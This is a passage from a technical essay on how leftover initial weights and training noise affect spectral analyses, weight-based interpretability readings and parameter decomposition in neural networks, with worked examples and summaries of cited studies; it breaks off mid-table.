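A random-looking bulk can also come from minibatch noise rather than leftover initial weights. In *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024) worked out how this noise affects the singular values by treating it as a random walk of the whole matrix, in which the squared singular values (the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$) repel one another.

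A symmetric 2 by 2 matrix with diagonal entries $a$ and $d$ and off-diagonal entry $b$ is enough to show why. The gap between its eigenvalues is

$$\sqrt{(a - d)^2 + 4b^2},$$

which is zero only if $a = d$ and $b = 0$ at the same time. Random noise rarely brings both quantities close to zero at once, so very small gaps are rare, as the Wigner surmise says. Noise from training can therefore produce the very gaps that Thamm and colleagues took as a sign of randomness.

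Aarts and colleagues tested this on restricted Boltzmann machines, models with one visible and one hidden layer, each of ten units. They trained 7,500 of them for each combination of learning rate and batch size. The best solution had four pairs of exactly equal eigenvalues, but in the trained models the two values in each pair had moved apart. The gaps followed the Wigner surmise, and their average size was proportional to the square root of the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so making the batch four times larger halved the average gap.

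*Random Matrix Theory for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a related paper from the same year, extends the analysis to a linear network with one hidden layer and leaves larger nonlinear networks to future work. The theory describes the state that training eventually settles into, which a real training run may not reach. It shows that minibatch noise can produce random-matrix statistics, but not how much of the bulk in a large network comes from this noise.

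Thamm and colleagues' lazy network provides more direct evidence. They trained it without weight decay, then subtracted the initial weights $W_0$. The gaps between the remaining matrix's singular values still followed the Wigner surmise, and most of its singular vectors still looked random. Training must have added this random-looking part, though it may still depend indirectly on the initialization, because the gradients in one layer depend on the random weights in the others.

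OLMo-2-1B is probably an extreme case, because the initial weights made up only about 0.01 percent of its matrices' squared norm by step 100,000. If the bulk of these matrices looks random, almost none of that randomness comes from the initial weights.

Even with the initial checkpoint, comparing singular vectors one by one is unreliable, because vectors with nearly equal singular values mix easily. For example, changing

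$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.001 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{to} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.001 & 0.001 \\ 0.001 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

rotates the singular vectors by 32 degrees. In a random matrix of width 4,096, neighbouring singular values are typically only about 0.0005 apart, so even a tiny change scrambles most of the vectors.

A more robust comparison takes each output direction $u_k$ and input direction $v_k$ of the trained matrix and calculates

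$$c_k = u_k^\top W_0\, v_k.$$

If the trained matrix is the initial one multiplied by $D$, then $c_k$ equals the trained singular value $\nu_k$ divided by $D$. If the two matrices are unrelated, $c_k$ is close to zero, typically about 0.016 at width 4,096. When neighbouring vectors mix, $u_k$ and $v_k$ mix in nearly the same way, so $c_k$ hardly changes. These numbers also split up the residue coefficient, since

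$$r = \frac{\sum_k \nu_k\, c_k}{\lVert W_0 \rVert^2}.$$

They therefore show whether the residue is in the bulk or the outliers, which the singular values alone can't.

### Weight decay and the fitted curve

Weight decay multiplies all the singular values of the initial matrix by the same factor $D$, so the bulk shrinks but keeps its shape. Comparing the trained matrix with the curve for its initial variance would reveal the shrinkage. Many studies instead fit the curve to the trained matrix's own variance, which hides the shrinkage. Staats and colleagues do this because some of Llama's matrices are strongly regularized. The LessWrong post *addendum basic facts about language models during training* similarly draws its random comparison matrices for Pythia from a distribution fitted to the trained weights.

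After this adjustment, a matrix that has shrunk by 98 percent looks the same as one that has not shrunk. A good fit therefore shows that the bulk has the right shape, but not that it has kept its original size or entries.

The fitted variance also includes the learned part, which can make the bulk look wider than it is. Suppose that decay has reduced a 4,096-wide initial matrix to 39 percent of its size, so that its upper edge has moved from 2 to 0.78. Training has also added 64 strong patterns with singular values of about 4. The squared norm is then

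$$0.39^2 \times 4096 + 64 \times 4^2 \approx 623 + 1024 = 1647.$$

A random matrix with this squared norm would have a bulk of singular values ending at 1.27. A learned pattern of strength 1 would produce a singular value of about 1.15, which is well outside the real bulk but inside this fitted one, so someone using the usual method would classify the pattern as random.

One way to avoid this is to fit only the middle of the distribution. Nishikawa and colleagues ignore the largest 20 percent and the smallest 20 percent of the singular values when they estimate the variance. This works as long as learned patterns have not spread into the middle 60 percent.

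### Language models

Staats and colleagues also checked whether the outliers in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B correspond to anything in the activations. For each input direction of a weight matrix, they found the most similar principal direction of the activations the matrix receives. In one BERT matrix of width 768, directions with singular values outside the bulk reached similarities above 0.5, whereas a random direction would typically reach about 0.12.

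In the tenth block of the two newer models, the match between outliers and activations depended on the type of matrix:

| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Large outliers match | Large outliers match |
| Key and value | Large outliers match | Large and small outliers match |
| Attention output | No clear outliers or matches | No clear outliers or matches |
| Up-projection, which widens the stream | Large and small outliers match | Large and small outliers match |
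| Down-projection, which narrows it again | Large and small outliers match | Little match |

This is good evidence that the outliers are related to what the network processes, because the activations provide a check that doesn't depend on the Marchenko-Pastur law. Staats and colleagues' other conclusion, that the attention-output matrices stay close to their initial random state, is much less secure.

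In Pythia's attention-output matrix, a match with the activations appeared within 1,000 steps and later faded, so the matrix learned something early and then changed again. A block closer to the output still showed a match at the end of training. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the initial values probably make up less than 1 percent of these matrices' final squared norm. These findings imply that the matrices changed substantially during training, although their singular values could still have a nearly random distribution.

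Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size and divided them into ten equal groups. To test which groups the model depends on, they set one group at a time to zero in all matrices of one type and measured how much worse the model predicted text from books. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage mostly decreased as the removed singular values got smaller. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values had much effect.

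In the two projection matrices of the fully connected blocks, however, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. Discarding singular values from smallest to largest would therefore remove some of the useful ones first.

### Why small singular values can matter

As in the projection test, the effect of removing a direction depends on both the weights and the activations along that direction. If the mean squared activation is 100, removing a singular value of 0.3 changes the layer's output by a mean square of $100 \times 0.3^2 = 9$. If the mean squared activation is 1, removing a singular value of 1 changes the output by a mean square of only 1. A small singular value therefore matters when activations along its direction are large, which fits the matches that Staats and colleagues found. The network may have learned to reduce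 the layer's response to such a direction without eliminating it.

Small learned singular values are easier to detect in rectangular matrices than in square ones. In the 3,072 by 768 example, a singular value of 0.3 lies well below 0.55, the lower edge of the random spectrum. A square random matrix already has singular values close to zero, so a small learned value would not stand out. The query and attention-output matrices of Pythia and Llama are square, so their lack of small outliers doesn't show that their small singular values are random.

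Cancedda, in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the signals responsible for attention sinks lie in the directions with the smallest singular values of the matrices that convert between tokens and activations. These signals have little direct effect on next-token scores, but other layers can still use them.

Fine-tuning seems to make small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between random seeds. When they removed the smallest tenth after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. In the final version of their paper, they report that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

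Staats and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning stores much of what it learns in the weak directions. But part of the difference could come from retraining, because only a model that loses these directions before fine-tuning can adapt to the loss. Resetting the weak directions to their pre-fine-tuning values, instead of to zero, would separate the two explanations. They also warn that pruning could undo safety training, but they did not test this.

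### When removing singular values helps

Sharma, Ash and Misra reported in 2023 that removing small singular values can improve a language model's answers without further training. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction, keeps only a chosen fraction of the singular values in one type of matrix in one layer. The gains came mainly on questions about facts that are rare in the training data.

Staats and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict between their results and those of Sharma and colleagues to whether the model was fine-tuned before singular values were removed. Sharma and colleagues did not fine-tune first, but Hsu and colleagues did in a 2022 study that found small singular values essential. The choice of layers may matter as much, because removal can help in a few selected layers and still do harm on average. Sharma and colleagues looked for the layers where removal helps,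 while Staats and colleagues removed the same group of singular values from every layer.

If a model improves when the weak singular directions of a weight matrix are removed, that doesn't show those directions were random. Suppose the strong directions give the correct answer a score of 2 and a wrong answer a score of 1, and the weak directions add 1.5 to the wrong answer. Removing the weak directions corrects the model's answer, even if training produced all of them. They could contain a common association that is useful elsewhere but outweighs a rare fact here.

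### Noise thresholds for pruning

Some pruning methods use the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur law as a cutoff and set every singular value below it to zero. In *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) do this during training, so the network can adapt to each removal. They report far fewer parameters with no loss of accuracy, and higher accuracy in fully connected networks. They tested the method on small image data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

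Their argument relies on the assumption that the random part of a matrix does not improve accuracy. This can be true of a matrix whose useful content is in a few strong directions, but it is false for the frozen random layers that some networks depend on, where removing most of the singular values reduced accuracy to chance.

The upper edge is also not the best cutoff for recovering a learned pattern from noise. An outlier just above the edge contains so much noise that keeping it can be worse than deleting it. In the square example, an outlier has the value $\gamma = t + 1/t$. Keeping it leaves a squared error of

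$$\gamma^2 + t^2 - 2\gamma t\left(1 - \frac{1}{t^2}\right),$$

while deleting it leaves $t^2$. Keeping it is better only if $t > \sqrt{3}$, or equivalently if the singular value exceeds $4/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.31$. Gavish and Donoho derived this cutoff in 2014. A pattern of strength 1.2 produces an outlier, but keeping that outlier leaves almost three times the error of deleting it. This calculation treats errors in all directions as equally bad, whereas a network is affected only by errors along directions that its activations use.

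Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the edge in trained image classifiers. One matches the middle 60 percent of the singular values to the law, and the other smooths the whole distribution and fits a curve to it. The table gives the number of singular values above the estimated edge in a fully connected network:

| Layer | Singular values | Above the edge, MNIST | Above the edge, CIFAR-10 |
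|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,024 | 51 or 47 | 226 or 260 |
| Second | 512 | 20 or 17 | 95 or 112 |

CIFAR-10 is the harder task, and its networks have four to seven times as many outliers. The law also fitted their singular values less well, and the two estimates differed by 15 to 18 percent. If 226 directions of the 1,024 by 3,072 first-layer matrix are enough, storing them takes 29 percent as many parameters as the full matrix.

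In a version of LeNet, a small convolutional classifier, compressing every layer with either estimate gave 76.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Choosing the better estimate for each layer gave 76.4 percent and removed 69.2 percent of the parameters. An earlier compression method reached 72.6 percent accuracy and removed 32.0 percent of the parameters. Nishikawa and colleagues do not give the accuracy before compression alongside these figures, so the results show that the thresholds beat the earlier method, but not how much compression reduced accuracy.

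To decide which estimate is better, they use the theorem on pattern strength to calculate a score for how closely the outliers' singular vectors should match the learned patterns. As they varied the number of singular values they kept, this score correlated with test accuracy at between 0.85 and 0.93. But the score covers only the singular values that the threshold keeps, so it can't reflect any learned pattern that the threshold has discarded.

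In the same experiment, with the learning rate fixed, a network trained on MNIST in batches of 256 images had fewer and smaller outliers than one trained in batches of 64. Nishikawa and colleagues interpret this as harm from overly large batches. But both networks trained for 30 passes through the data, so the one with larger batches took a quarter as many steps. It may simply have stayed closer to its initialization, leaving more of what it learned below the threshold.

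Removing the singular values inside the bulk lowered accuracy on MNIST from 98.3 to 94.2 percent, more than tripling the error rate, so the supposedly random part contained something the network used. That could be weak learned patterns or initial random weights to which the other layers had adapted. Adding $rW_0$ back to the outliers, without the rest of the bulk, would help distinguish the two. If accuracy recovered, the network was probably relying on its initial weights; if not, it was more likely relying on the weak learned patterns.

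## How leftover weights distort direct readings of a network

Singular values summarize a whole matrix, but researchers often want to know what one neuron or one connection does. They plot weights as pictures, translate directions into words, or multiply matrices to see which parts of a network connect. Random weights can produce convincing results with all three methods.

### Pictures and word lists

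The simplest way to read a neuron's weights directly is to draw them in the layout of its inputs, as the scikit-learn tutorial does for MNIST. Suppose a neuron starts with 784 random weights of standard deviation 1/28, which have a norm of about 1. Training then adds a pattern that also has norm 1 and covers the image evenly. The picture is half pattern and half noise, so the neuron looks half random even though it is well tuned. For an image that matches the pattern, the learned part contributes about 28 times as much to the neuron's sum as the random part typically does.

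Researchers can try to interpret a singular vector of a language model's weight matrix by listing the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, cite evidence that singular vectors of transformer weights often give interpretable directions. A random direction can also give a sensible list. In a model with width 768 and 50,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between a random direction and an embedding has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The best match is typically 4.2 standard deviations out, at 0.15. If that match is a singular noun and its plural's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it, the plural will be 3.4 standard deviations out on average, which ranks about 17th. Related words can therefore appear together because their embeddings are similar, even if the direction means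 nothing.

### False connections from random weights

The third method measures connections between features, which are directions in activation space that researchers associate with a concept. If one feature writes along the unit vector $u$, another reads along the unit vector $v$, and the matrix $W$ lies between them, the strength of their connection is

$$c = v^\top W u = \sum_{j,k} v_j\, W_{jk}\, u_k.$$

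Let $W$ be a 768 by 768 matrix of untouched initial weights with variance 1/768, and choose $u$ and $v$ without looking at $W$. The entries are independent, so

$$\text{Var}(c) = \frac{1}{768} \sum_{j,k} v_j^2\, u_k^2 = \frac{1}{768},$$

and the standard deviation is 0.036. With 25,000 features on each side, there are 625 million pairs. The expected maximum of $n$ such values is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations, which is 6.4 here, or a strength of 0.23. If the features point in many different directions, a closer estimate is 6.0, or 0.22.

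| Standard deviations | Strength, all initial weights kept | Strength, 10% kept | False positive connections above this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.144 | 0.0144 | about 20,000 |
| 5 | 0.180 | 0.0180 | about 180 |
| 6 | 0.217 | 0.0217 | about 0.6 |

If all the initial weights remained, a learned connection of strength 0.15 would rank behind about 10,000 false ones. Looking at one feature at a time doesn't help, because the strongest of a feature's 25,000 false connections would typically also have a strength of about 0.15.

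If the initial weights shrink to 10 percent of their original size, the false connections shrink tenfold, and the learned connection of 0.15 is much larger than they are. But if weight decay also shrinks the learned connection tenfold, the ranking stays the same. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the residue relative to what the network has learned.

Randomness from training has the same effect as leftover initialization. For unit directions, the standard deviation of $c$ equals the typical size of the random entries, whatever produced them. In OLMo-2-1B, decay had reduced the initial values to about 0.0004 by step 100,000, while typical entries were about 0.04. If those entries were mostly training noise, false connections would be roughly 100 times as strong as those from leftover initialization alone.

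The calculation doesn't apply to directions computed from the matrix itself. For example, the top pair of singular vectors of the same random matrix has a connection strength of about 2, or 55 standard deviations.

### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

Ordinary activation functions make it hard to trace a layer's output back to its inputs. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using layers in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input $x$, giving $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$. The output along any chosen direction, such as the score for the digit 5, then has the form $x^\top Q x$, where $Q$ combines the products $w v^\top$ from all the units.

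Take a single unit with $w = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$. Its matrix splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The antisymmetric part contributes $-x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_1 = 0$ for every input, so a reader can discard it. The symmetric part gives $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. In general, the symmetric part has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1 with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the output is

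$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2.$$

The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues show which input patterns most affect the score.

In networks trained on MNIST, these eigenvectors look like pen strokes or whole digits. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 across training runs. Unrelated random patterns would have similarities near zero, so this is strong evidence that the top eigenvectors are learned. But without regularization, the eigenvectors also put large weights on a few outlying pixels.

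Pearce and colleagues tested two remedies. Adding random noise to the input images made the top eigenvectors cleaner, concentrating them on fewer pixels. Weight decay hardly changed the eigenvectors but lowered the rank, leaving fewer important eigenvalues. According to the paper's main text, noise also lowered the rank, but in the appendix's measurements it raised the number of important eigenvalues.

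A linear neuron shows why noise cleans up unused weights. Add independent noise $n$ with variance $\tau^2$ to every input. The average loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot (x + n) - y)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot x - y)^2\big] + \tfrac12\,\tau^2 \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The gradient gains a term $\tau^2 w$, which acts in every direction, including directions in which the data never vary. Pixels that are black in every image are no longer black during training, so random weights on them now cause errors. With plain gradient descent, an unused component shrinks to $e^{-\tau^2 A}$ times its initial value, where $A$ is the accumulated learning rate. For $\tau^2 = 0.01$ and $A = 500$, less than 1 percent remains.

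Short training runs may explain why weight decay did so little for the eigenvectors, even though noise is equivalent to L2 regularization for this neuron. The standard settings were a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 1 and 20 to 100 passes through the data in batches of 2,048, or about 600 to 3,000 steps. If the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to zero, weights on permanently black pixels would, without noise, have kept 74 percent of their initial values after the shortest runs and 22 percent after the longest.

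Noise in the images reaches a later layer only through the earlier ones, so it cannot act on directions that those layers cannot produce. Adding noise directly to each layer's inputs avoids this limit. When Pearce and colleagues did this in the earlier paper, the large weights at the image edges disappeared and accuracy rose from 98.05 to 98.34 percent.

The edge weights can affect the network's output when the input is unusual. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors of an unregularized network to design patterns that cover only edge pixels lit in fewer than 1 percent of images. Adding these patterns to images caused more errors than adding scrambled versions of them. They attribute the vulnerability to overfitting, but Melamed and colleagues' work on perpendicular perturbations suggests that leftover random weights would allow the same attack. Comparing the edge weights with their starting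 values would distinguish the two explanations.

### Interference between learned features

False connections can also come from learning. Language models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, if three unit vectors are spread evenly in a plane, each pair has an inner product of $-0.5$. If three unrelated features use these directions, each one changes the readings of the other two by half its strength.

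Training can choose which features disturb each other, but it cannot remove the overlap. For $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$, the mean squared inner product between different vectors is at least

$$\frac{n - d}{d\,(n - 1)}.$$

With 25,000 features in 768 dimensions, the square root of this bound is 0.0355. The random initial matrix gave connections with a standard deviation of 0.0361. Crowded features and leftover weights can therefore produce false connections of nearly the same typical size.

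*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, defines *interference weights* as connections between interpretable parts of a model that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. It studies a model with one layer, a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced the model's fully connected block with a transcoder, a network that imitates the block using more interpretable features. They multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and outputs to get 331 million *virtual weights*.

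To separate size from use, they estimated how much each virtual weight changes the predictions. For a weight $w$ that feeds the score of token $j$, the estimate is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j\,(1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of the token. A large weight does almost nothing if the token is always very unlikely when the source is active. This is the case for the connection from "IN" to "utions". Among all the connections from "IN" to output tokens, the median size is about a third of the largest, but the median effect is 10,000 times smaller than the largest effect.

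Removing the 70 percent of virtual weights with the smallest estimated effects raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Anthropic's researchers had previously found that many virtual weights in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence.

Large weights can also mislead when other inputs cancel their effects. One feature in the small model responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text. Attention supplies nearly opposite position inputs, so the two add up to a roughly constant value. Reading only the direct weights would suggest that the feature tracks position. Other features are easy to read, such as one for Chinese text that has its largest weights on parts of Chinese characters, and those weights help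 the predictions.

Interference comes from the learned features themselves, so it would remain even if training erased every trace of the initial matrix. Residue is what remains of that matrix. It can connect two features even in a network with plenty of room for both, and weight decay removes it. The two kinds of connection look alike because both are sums of many small products of mostly unrelated numbers, and such sums tend to follow a normal distribution. The note reports that the virtual weights it examined are approximately normal, but this doesn't show whether they came from interference or residue.

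The small model trained for 11,933 steps without weight decay, so its interference weights could include leftover initial values. The note's definition of interference weights would cover these leftovers, since it depends on what a weight does, regardless of its origin. Recalculating the connection from "IN" to "utions" with the initial embeddings would show whether it was already strong before training.

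### Interpretability scores for random networks

The features at the ends of a connection may also be weaker evidence about training than they seem. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Another language model then describes the text that activates each feature, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

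In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained checkpoint and with two versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so no token had a consistent embedding.

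In many settings, the scores of the trained and random models overlapped. Heap and colleagues present the main scores only as graphs, but they also list individual results for 16 features from each version of Pythia-6.9B. The averages of those results are:

| Version | Score (0.5 is guessing) | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Untrained checkpoint | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| All weights randomized | 0.87 | 0.09 |
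| Randomized except the embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Trained, inconsistent embeddings | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With only 16 features each, the small differences between the first four scores mean little.

Token entropy is low when a feature responds to only a few different tokens. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "vegetables" that is easy to describe and involves no learned computation. In the trained model, entropy averaged 0.14 for features from the first half of the network and 0.52 for features from the second half. This fits Heap and colleagues' broader finding that features in trained models become less tied to single tokens in later layers.

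They tested one model family, one data set and one model for writing descriptions. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. The results show that a high average score is not enough evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found learned features in a trained model. They stress that the results do not show that sparse autoencoders fail to find such features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a related test that randomizes part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with random feature directions or activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In an artificial task with known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

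### Repeating a reading on random weights

All these methods need the same control, which is to repeat the reading on weights that contain nothing learned. For connection strengths, write the trained matrix as $W = rW_0 + L$, where $L$ is the remainder. Then

$$v^\top W u = r\, v^\top W_0\, u + v^\top L\, u.$$

Anyone with the initial checkpoint can calculate the first term for each connection. If a connection has strength 0.20 in the trained matrix and 0.15 in the initial one, the residue accounts for 0.015 of the trained strength when $r = 0.1$ and 0.135 when $r = 0.9$. These figures are approximate because $r$ is an average over directions. Eigenvectors and singular vectors do not add up this way, so they require rerunning the whole analysis on $W_0$.

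The initial checkpoint contains no training noise. To cover that as well, one can decompose the trained matrix as $U \Sigma V^\top$ and replace $U$ and $V$ with random orthogonal matrices. The new matrix has the same singular values but random directions. For fixed unit vectors, its connection strengths have standard deviation

$$\frac{\lVert W \rVert}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{out}}}},$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the Frobenius norm. A connection stronger than any found in several such matrices is unlikely to be random.

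This second control is conservative because the learned part of the matrix also raises the standard deviation. In a 4,096-wide matrix that keeps 39 percent of its initial weights and has 64 learned patterns of strength 4, the residue alone gives a standard deviation of 0.006, but the control gives 0.010. A cutoff based on the control could therefore miss some weaker learned connections.

Pearce and colleagues made a similar comparison in a small language model trained on children's stories. One feature activates after words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely. Its matrix $Q$ had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and $-0.66$, which they plotted against the spectrum of a random symmetric matrix with the same standard deviation. An estimate of the feature's activation from the two corresponding eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the true activation, or 0.76 when they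 counted only cases in which the feature was active.

The random weights used as a control should match the scale of the trained weights. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks randomized to match the trained weights' variance resembled the trained network more closely on several measures than the untrained checkpoint did. They suspect that the size of the weights explains this. Using an untrained checkpoint without rescaling it could make a trained network look more distinctive than it is. If the reading depends on features from an autoencoder, the control also needs a new autoencoder trained on the random network, since the original features reflect what the trained network learned.

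Neither control rules out interference, because a connection between learned features can be far stronger than chance and still be useless. A connection that was already present at initialization may still be useful, since some networks depend on their random weights.

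## How parameter decomposition handles weights that do nothing

Researchers can test whether part of a weight matrix matters by removing it and checking whether the output changes. *Parameter decomposition* uses this test to decide how to split a network. It divides the weights into components and trains them so that each input needs only a few. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the latest version of the method, gives the example of a language model that has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On text where this fact is irrelevant, removing it from the weights should not affect the predictions.

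### Components and their importance

Recent versions write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Component $c$ reads the activation vector $a$ along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, so it contributes $(v_c \cdot a)\,u_c$ to the output. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but here the components need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

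An auxiliary network estimates how important each component is on each input $x$, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training then runs the original network with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

where each $r_c$ lies between 0 and 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the component stays intact. If $g_c$ is 0, it can be intact, absent or anything in between. Training adjusts the components and the importance estimates so that the output stays the same whatever the values of $r_c$, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

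Removing all the unimportant components together would be a weaker test, because it would miss components that cancel each other out. If one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5, so both count as important.

### From gradients to adversarial ablation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced parameter decomposition and explained why partial removal matters. Suppose someone trains a separate network for each task, then adds one last component equal to the original weights minus the sum of these networks' weights. The components sum to the original weights, and each input needs only one of them, but they may have nothing to do with how the original network works. This decomposition fails a test that partially removes the unused components, because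 leaving the last one half on would spoil the output.

Their method estimated importance from gradients and kept a fixed number of components per batch. Each component was as large as the whole network, which limited the experiments to toy models. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) instead used rank-one components, learned their importances and chose the values of $r_c$ at random. They gave the method 20 components for the weight matrix of a toy network that compresses five inputs into two numbers. Five components matched the matrix's five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

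Random values of $r_c$ mostly test the average case. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports that decompositions trained with random values could still fail badly for particular combinations. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also uses gradient ascent to search for the values that change the output most, and trains the components to keep that change small.

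### Where the unused weights go

Braun and colleagues expect components to ignore directions along which there are no activations. But if the components must sum to the whole matrix, the weights along those directions have to go somewhere. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 1 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that the third input is always zero. One component can read the first input and another the second. The third column could then be:

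- a third component, which no input ever needs
- part of the two useful components, if they read along $(1, 0, 0.3)$ and $(0, 1, -0.2)$
- left out of the components altogether.

The outputs and the importances of the two useful components are the same in all three cases. In the second case, though, someone reading the components would wrongly conclude that both respond to the third input.

A toy model from the two 2025 papers shows how leftover weights in the components could go unnoticed. It embeds 100 inputs in a stream of 1,000 numbers, which feeds 50 neurons. The activations span at most 100 directions, so at least 900 of the neurons' input directions never receive a signal. Stochastic parameter decomposition found 100 components for the neurons' incoming weights, one per input. To compare the components with the original weights, Bushnaq and colleagues first multiplied both by the embedding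 matrix. This discards everything in the 900 unused directions, so the components could contain leftover weights there and still match the original perfectly.

The 2026 method makes room for the third case with a remainder term:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

The remainder, the part of the weights that the components leave out, has an importance of 0 by definition, so the network has to work with it present, absent or partly removed. Unlike the components, the remainder can have any rank, and it could contain complicated computations that the ablation tests miss, so Bushnaq and colleagues also penalize its mean squared size.

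The size penalty discourages leaving unused weights in the remainder, but a component that is never needed can hold them without penalty, as can the unused directions of a component that is needed. A small remainder is therefore weak evidence that a matrix contains little residue.

### A 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings and split the other 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, into 38,912 components. Of these, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million.

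| Layer | Alive components | Components needed per position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 |

If the original matrices have full rank, as trained matrices normally do, the live components cannot sum to them. Each layer has six matrices of rank up to 768, for a total rank of up to 4,608. The second layer's 848 live components can supply at most 848 of that, so dead components and the remainder must supply at least 3,760, or about 82 percent. The directions they supply may be very weak, because rank doesn't measure strength.

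At the end of training, the mean squared entry of the remainder was 0.0000024 across all the decomposed weights, so a typical entry was about 0.0015. If the original weights have a typical size of 0.02, the remainder holds about 0.6 percent of their squared norm, though this share can differ between matrices. Each query and key matrix got only 512 components, so if the matrix has full rank, its remainder must cover at least 256 of its 768 directions.

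The remainder is probably too small to contain all of the initialization residue. The model trained for 100,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0003, which followed a cosine schedule down to a tenth of the peak. If the decay was decoupled, it would have shrunk the initial values to about 19 percent of their original size. With an initial standard deviation of 0.02, that leaves a typical size of 0.0038, provided that gradients neither cancelled nor reinforced the initial values. A remainder with typical entries of 0.0015 could account for at most 40 percent of this residue, and the rest would be in the components. If the decay was instead an L2 penalty inside Adam, weights that received no gradient would be close to zero, and there would be little residue to account for.

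Without the remainder, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. The difference is small, although the original model took the last 18 percent of its training to improve by that much. Keeping only the components with nonzero importance at each position raised the loss to 2.94, which the original reached after 12 percent of its training. The components with zero importance therefore still have some combined effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text.

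There is better evidence that the live components reflect real structure. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an experiment that rescaled a single component of the same model, whose label mentioned only German. With as few as four German training tokens, the rescaling reduced the model's German predictions to the level of uniform guessing and barely affected English. In longer runs, it also left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian. The experiment didn't test the dead components or the remainder.

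### What adversarial ablation reveals

To test the importance estimates, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful ways to remove unnecessary components and measured how far the predictions diverged from the original model's:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
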